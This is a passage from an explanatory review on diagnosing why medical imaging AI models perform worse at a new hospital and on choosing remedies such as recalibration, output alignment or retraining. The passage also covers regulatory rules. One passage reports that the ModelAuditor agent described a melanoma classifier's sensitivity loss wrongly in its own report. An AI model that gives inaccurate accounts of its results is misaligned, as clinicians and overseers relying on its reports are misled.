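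They argue that the persistence arises because corner text correlates with how common disease is at each institution, so it helps the model predict the label and training does not discourage its use. They did not show this for their own training images. They also used only 200 images and small learning steps, so the head may not have had enough training to change. They say the decisive experiment would compare fine-tuning on images with consistent text to fine-tuning on images with the text removed. Until someone runs it, the result shows only that brief local retraining can leave such a head unchanged.

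### Two readings of a null result

If the head makes a classifier rely on text, switching off the head should change predictions mainly on affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tried this in a version of the network that other developers had trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The predicted label changed in 10 of 200 images, 4.9% of the affected ones and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). A second classifier also showed no difference between the groups. Switching off three heads at once changed the predicted label in 9.8% of affected images and 11.7% of the others (p = 0.532).

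Muhumuza and Kalenzi interpret this as redundancy, meaning that other heads carry the same information about the text, so the classifier still gets it without these three. If they are right, the shortcut is still there and could cause failures at a hospital that marks its X-rays differently, but removing a few heads would not reveal it.

The other possibility is that the classifiers don't use the text. Networks compute many things that have no effect on their final output, and this head comes from a network that had never been trained on X-rays. Its attention to the corner could be left over from training on everyday photographs.

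Removing three heads doesn't rule out the second reading, despite the study's claim, because a classifier that ignores the text would give the same null result. It is also unclear whether all three heads respond to text. Two of them qualified because their attention was unusually focused, but their highest weight on any patch was about 0.09, which the study calls comparable to that of many unfocused heads.

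Comparing the classifiers' predictions on the X-rays with and without corner text could separate the two interpretations more simply. The team already had both versions of the images, but the study reports only how removing the text changed the head's attention, not how it changed the diagnosis. If the predictions change, the classifiers use the text, and the null result from removing heads points to redundancy. If they don't, the text is probably irrelevant to these classifiers on these images.

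For hospital B, an unusual head is therefore reason to test the model with edited images, but not yet enough to reject or retrain it.

### Heads that do change the answer

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) selected attention heads by their effect on the output. They asked medical vision-language models questions about images and added a misleading sentence to each question. To find the layers responsible for the resulting errors, they replaced a layer's activations with those from the same question without the misleading sentence and measured how far this restored the original answer. Within those layers, they picked heads whose removal reduced the error but barely hurt performance on ordinary questions. These made up less than 1% of all heads.

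On a set of radiology questions, Hulu-Med 4B followed the misleading text 44.6% of the time when it came just before the question. Removing the chosen heads lowered this to 14.4%, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 40.8%. A separate group of heads affected how often the model declined to answer when the researchers masked the important part of the image. It declined in 37.9% of cases with all heads intact, 65.2% with that group removed, and 45.5% with random heads removed instead.

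This comes closer to the standard for a mechanistic diagnosis, because the intervention changes the specific error and random heads serve as a control. How well the models keep their ordinary abilities is less clear. Zhu and colleagues report that very few answers went from correct to wrong, but they seem to have counted these only on questions with misleading text. Subtracting them from the answers that went from wrong to correct gives exactly the drop in misled answers.

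The repair was also incomplete. When the misleading sentence came right before the answer, Hulu-Med 4B followed it 98.2% of the time before the heads were removed and 70.3% of the time afterward. Zhu and colleagues suggest that text in that position influences the answer through a shorter route that bypasses the heads they found. They created both kinds of failure themselves, by adding sentences and masking images, so the study doesn't show whether the same method could find the heads responsible for a drop in performance at a new hospital, where nobody knows in advance what changed.

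## Choosing a remedy from the diagnosis

Once a team identifies a likely cause of the performance gap, it can choose a remedy that addresses that cause. For each remedy, there is a result that would confirm the choice.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline fault | Repair the data feed | The score recovers on the same scans after a correct export, with the model unchanged |
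| Prevalence shift | Recalibrate, or move the threshold | Sensitivity and specificity match the source hospital's, and PPV changes as the formula predicts |
| Acquisition shift | Harmonise the images (process them to look alike) or align the model's outputs | The same patients score worse on the new scanner, and the correction closes the gap on labelled scans |
| Annotation shift | Settle the reference standard, then rescore | Experts from the two hospitals disagree on the same scans, and the gap shrinks under a common rule |
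| Unseen kinds of patient | Collect labels and retrain, or restrict use | Failures concentrate in a group the source data lacked, even on the same scanner and under the same labelling rule |
| Shortcut | Change the training data and retest | Editing the feature alone changes the prediction, and no longer does so after retraining |

Only the last two rows call for retraining. For a pure prevalence shift, a short formula is enough. If the model gives well-calibrated probabilities at hospital A, where the prevalence is π_A, the team can correct them for hospital B by working in odds:

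odds at B = odds at A × [π_B / (1 − π_B)] / [π_A / (1 − π_A)]

If 20% of patients at A and 5% at B have MS lesions, the multiplier for the odds is 0.21. A predicted 50% chance of lesions at A then corresponds to a 17% chance at B.

According to *Causality matters in medical imaging*, annotation shift has no clear solution without assumptions about why the labels changed, and a team may have to relabel part of the data. Retraining on B's labels first would teach the model B's labeling rule, even if the original rule is better.

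If the model relies on a shortcut, more local data may not help. Brief fine-tuning on X-rays left an attention head that attended to corner text almost unchanged. The team has to change the training data so that the shortcut feature no longer predicts the label, for example by balancing disease rates across hospitals, and then repeat the test with edited images.

### A kidney model and a change of file format

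*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that found the right repair after trying the wrong one. Their model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, will need surgery. Before using it in care, the team ran a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions for new patients in real time but clinicians don't see the predictions.

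The model's AUC fell from 0.90 on the development data to 0.50 in the trial, where it classified every kidney as obstructed. The team considered three possible causes: the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the images looked different even after the same processing. The first two differences were statistically significant, so the team gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but the AUC rose only to 0.51.

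They then noticed that the development images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the image-only model reached an AUC of 0.84 with no new training data. The study doesn't establish which property of the files mattered. A team that had stopped at the first significant difference might have spent months collecting scans of younger infants.

The repair restored the model's ability to rank patients, but the threshold chosen during development was too low for the new images. At that threshold, sensitivity was 0.99, well above the 90% target, while specificity was 0.26, compared with 0.69 on the development data.

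### Targeted and generic retraining

If retraining is the right remedy, a diagnosis can also help a team decide what to change in the training data. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent that recommends such changes. It uses a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to run a series of tests on an image classifier.

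The user supplies the classifier and a sample of images like those used to develop it. The agent asks about the medical task and where the classifier will be used, including the scanners, lighting, image compression and patients. Two copies of the language model then debate which of 22 image alterations match that setting and, guided by the Metrics Reloaded framework, which metrics to use. In one debate, one copy proposed heavy JPEG compression, the other objected that the user had described the images as similar in quality, and they settled on mild compression.

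Software applies the chosen alterations at several strengths, by default to 10% of the images, and measures the effect of each. The agent then writes a report on the likely failures and recommends augmentations for retraining. Augmentations are random alterations of the training images that teach a model to tolerate such changes. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than $0.50.

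Kuhn and Buettner first audited a prize-winning melanoma classifier, telling the agent that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness lowered its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The agent wrote that this meant missing every third melanoma, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half. A clinic would need to check the agent's written claims against its numbers.

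They then tested the recommendations on three tasks, using four network architectures and three training runs for each:

- In histopathology, the networks looked for cancer in lymph-node tissue and faced slides from a hospital with a different staining protocol.
- In radiology, they learned from CheXpert chest X-rays and faced X-rays from the NIH collection.
- In dermatology, they learned to classify skin lesions from a Vienna clinic and faced images from an Australian practice.

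The comparison was with no augmentation and with AutoAugment, a fixed set of alterations that other researchers had developed for everyday photographs. Averaging the published results over the four architectures gives these scores on the new data:

| Task | Metric (out of 100) | No augmentation | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histopathology | Balanced accuracy | 86.1 | 92.0 | 93.7 |
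| Radiology | AUC | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Dermatology | AUC | 78.5 | 73.0 | 80.9 |

Targeting the augmentation mattered most in dermatology, where AutoAugment lowered the AUC for three of the four architectures. In radiology, targeted augmentation beat AutoAugment by a negligible 0.1 to 0.7 points. Both kinds of augmentation also raised the AUC on CheXpert itself, so either one narrowed the gap between the two collections only from 3.9 points to 3.0.

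The abstract's claim that the recommendations recovered 15–25% of lost performance doesn't match these results. In histopathology, balanced accuracy without augmentation was 98.8 at familiar hospitals and 86.1 at the new one, and ModelAuditor's augmentations recovered 7.6 points, or 60% of the loss. The 15% may be the 14.7-point gain of the architecture that improved most.

These tests support choosing augmentations to suit the setting, but they are weaker evidence that the agent can diagnose a failure. The agent never saw the new hospital's images, so it was predicting failures rather than explaining one. AutoAugment is also a weak baseline, and a comparison with alterations chosen by a specialist in medical imaging would be a better test of the agent. All 22 alterations change the image, so an audit can't detect annotation shift or a new kind of patient. ModelAuditor handles only classification,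 so it can't audit hospital B's segmentation model.

### Aligning outputs after a scanner change

Some acquisition shifts need no retraining. A new scanner can shift all of a model's scores without changing how the model ranks patients, so that only the threshold is wrong. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by matching the distribution of scores from the new scanner to that from the old one.

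Let F_old(s) be the share of the old scanner's scores at or below s, and F_new(s) the same share for the new scanner. The corrected score is

s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

Suppose a score of 0.70 is higher than 95% of the new scanner's scores. The method replaces it with the score that was higher than 95% of the old scanner's scores, say 0.40. The threshold doesn't change. The method needs no labels from the new scanner. It can't change the AUC, because it keeps patients in the same order.

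The team tested alignment on a model that detects breast cancer, using mammograms from three scanners that were not in its training data. They measured Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On one scanner, alignment raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651. On the other two, the index stayed at about 0.60 and 0.64, because alignment restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity by trading one for the other. As few as 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough, which a busy screening site collects within days.

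The method assumes that the disease is about as common among the new scanner's patients as among the old one's. If prevalence has changed instead of the scanner, alignment does harm. In the earlier MS flag example, 20% of patients at hospital A have lesions, and the model flags 260 of every 1,000. Alignment forces it to flag 260 of every 1,000 at hospital B as well.

| Patients with lesions at B, per 1,000 | Without alignment | With alignment |
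|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 flagged, 95 of them false alarms | 260 flagged, at least 210 of them false alarms |
| 500 | 500 flagged, 50 patients with lesions missed | 260 flagged, at least 240 patients with lesions missed |

In the second row, which could be a specialist clinic, sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.52 at best, even though nothing had been wrong with the model. The team can't foresee this from the scores alone, because a drop in the share of high scores could mean fainter images or healthier patients. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of the shift is unknown. If the team knows the new prevalence, it can resample the old scanner's cases to match it before aligning.

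### What retraining can gain and lose

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines when retraining helps, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts without waiting for outcomes, the study compares the model's output distributions for source and target patients.

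The test detected shifts between age groups, between types of hospital and after changes in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests. The model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 alongside the blood-test shifts. Upgrading another blood test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift, so a known change in the data may not need a response.

The value of retraining depended on the type of hospital. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it slightly more for community hospitals, by 0.05. But fine-tuning on more and more community data steadily worsened performance at the academic hospitals. One academic hospital did best with a model trained without another hospital's data. A vendor that retrains a shared model to suit one hospital could therefore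 make it worse at another.

Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model over time. Retraining when the shift test raised an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and training for too long made the model forget what it had learned earlier. They report that alarm-triggered updating raised the AUC by 0.44 during the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with leaving the model alone. That figure is hard to believe because AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, and nothing else in the results suggests it fell that far. Alarm-triggered updating may still have improved the AUC.

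A retrained model still has to be validated on patients it hasn't seen. To estimate a failure rate of about 4% to within two percentage points, a team needs about 370 labelled patients at each hospital, on top of those used for training.

### Rules on changing a regulated model

A hospital that bought its model usually can't retrain it, and the manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to do so. In the United States, manufacturers can ask for that permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and what effect they may have. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer doesn't have to file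 a new submission for each change the plan covers.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new marketing submission, so the diagnosis affects the paperwork as well as the engineering. If hospital B's export software is broken, the hospital can repair it without altering the device. If the model needs training on a new kind of patient, the manufacturer must check whether its predetermined change control plan allows for that. Automatic alignment of outputs also changes how a device behaves, and Roschewitz and colleagues say that manufacturers would have to agree such changes with regulators and keep people overseeing them.

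The American rules on monitoring a model after sale are less settled. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked manufacturers and hospitals how they detect declining performance, what triggers a closer look and how they respond, but stated that it was not proposing policy. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI also covers monitoring. It is neither draft nor final guidance, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

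The European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for surveillance after sale (*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*). But the manufacturer may not have the local labels or scanner records needed to explain a failure, so it depends on hospitals like B to share them.

### From first alarm to decision

The methods described so far can be put in a rough order, starting with the checks that take less work because they may make the later ones unnecessary. This order is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose hospital B first notices that mean Dice has fallen from 0.80 to 0.62, and its experts have outlined the lesions of 200 patients.

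As before, the team defines a failure as a changed decision about whether to review a patient's treatment. The model fails on 30 of the 200 patients at B (15%), compared with 4% at A.

The team should restrict or withdraw the model at this point, before anyone knows the cause. It should have set a limit in advance, say 6%, and should act on the observed rate without waiting for statistical significance. If the failures all came from one scanner, the hospital could switch the model off for that scanner alone. Here nobody yet knows which patients the model is safe for, so radiologists read every scan without it, while it keeps running silently to supply data for the search for the cause. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it couldn't adapt to the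 changing mix of patients. Withdrawal can also harm patients if radiologists miss lesions that the model would have found, so the limit should depend on how well radiologists do without it.

Next the team checks the pipeline logs and finds that the export software skipped the brightness rescaling for 50 scans. After a correct export, the model fails on 22 patients instead of 30.

The team then relabels a sample by having experts from both hospitals outline the same 60 scans. They find that B's radiologist leaves out lesions under three millimetres. The hospitals agree on one rule and rescore all the patients at both sites, because changing the rule only at B would make the comparison unfair. A's failure rate stays at 4%, and B's failures fall to 16.

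Once the data and labels are correct, the team compares the model's failure rates across patient groups. The model fails on 10 of the 40 patients who have had brain surgery (25%) and on 6 of the other 160 (3.8%). A test for shift shows that hospital A's training data included nobody with earlier brain surgery, which probably explains the difference.

The export fault accounts for 4 percentage points of the original 11-point gap, the labelling rule for 3 and the surgery patients for 4. Repairing the faults in another order might have split the gap differently, a problem that Shapley shares address, but each cause needs its own repair whatever its exact share.

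Before paying for new labels, the team tests the suspected cause by editing the ten scans on which the model failed. With the cavity left by surgery filled with healthy-looking tissue, the model leads to the right decision in seven of the ten. Editing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the brain corrects only one. The cavity itself, rather than some other feature of these patients, therefore seems to cause the failures.

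The hospital can now replace the full withdrawal with a restriction, using the model only for patients without earlier brain surgery while radiologists read the other scans unaided. With 6 failures in 160 cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 2% to 8%. That range includes rates above the limit, so the team keeps checking a random sample. The team also asks the manufacturer to retrain the model on labelled scans from surgery patients and to test the result on new patients from both hospitals.

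### The case for retraining first

A full diagnosis takes time, and patients may go without a useful model in the meantime. If labels are plentiful and updating takes few resources, it may be quicker to retrain the model, test it on new patients and investigate only if it performs poorly. The Toronto mortality model suits this approach. Its labels arrive within two weeks at no extra cost, because hospitals record deaths anyway, and the team updated it after alarms without first finding the cause of each one. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* treats regular maintenance as a normal part of running a clinical model.

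The evidence for diagnosing before retraining is also limited. Kwong and colleagues never tried retraining their kidney model on the PNG files, which might have worked as well as converting them. The best direct comparison is the intensive care study, where adding older patients, the group identified by an attribution analysis, worked better than merging all the data, but that study covered only one model and one pair of regions.

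Retraining first is risky because the test data usually come from the same place as the new training data. At hospital B, a retrained model would learn from 50 badly exported scans and from outlines that leave out small lesions, and it could then score well on test scans with the same faults. It might fail again once somebody repaired the export software. Retraining without labels is riskier still, because a model that learns from its own outlines can keep missing the same areas, as happened with self-training on the spleen. The gains also seem unreliable, since the supply-chain models benefited unevenly from quarterly retraining.

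Diagnosing first is probably cheaper for hospital B, where every label is a hand-drawn outline and the manufacturer controls the model. A hospital with free labels and its own model could reasonably retrain first, provided it spends a day or two checking the export logs and having a second expert relabel a few dozen cases. It should also test the new model on the original hospital's patients before replacing the old one.
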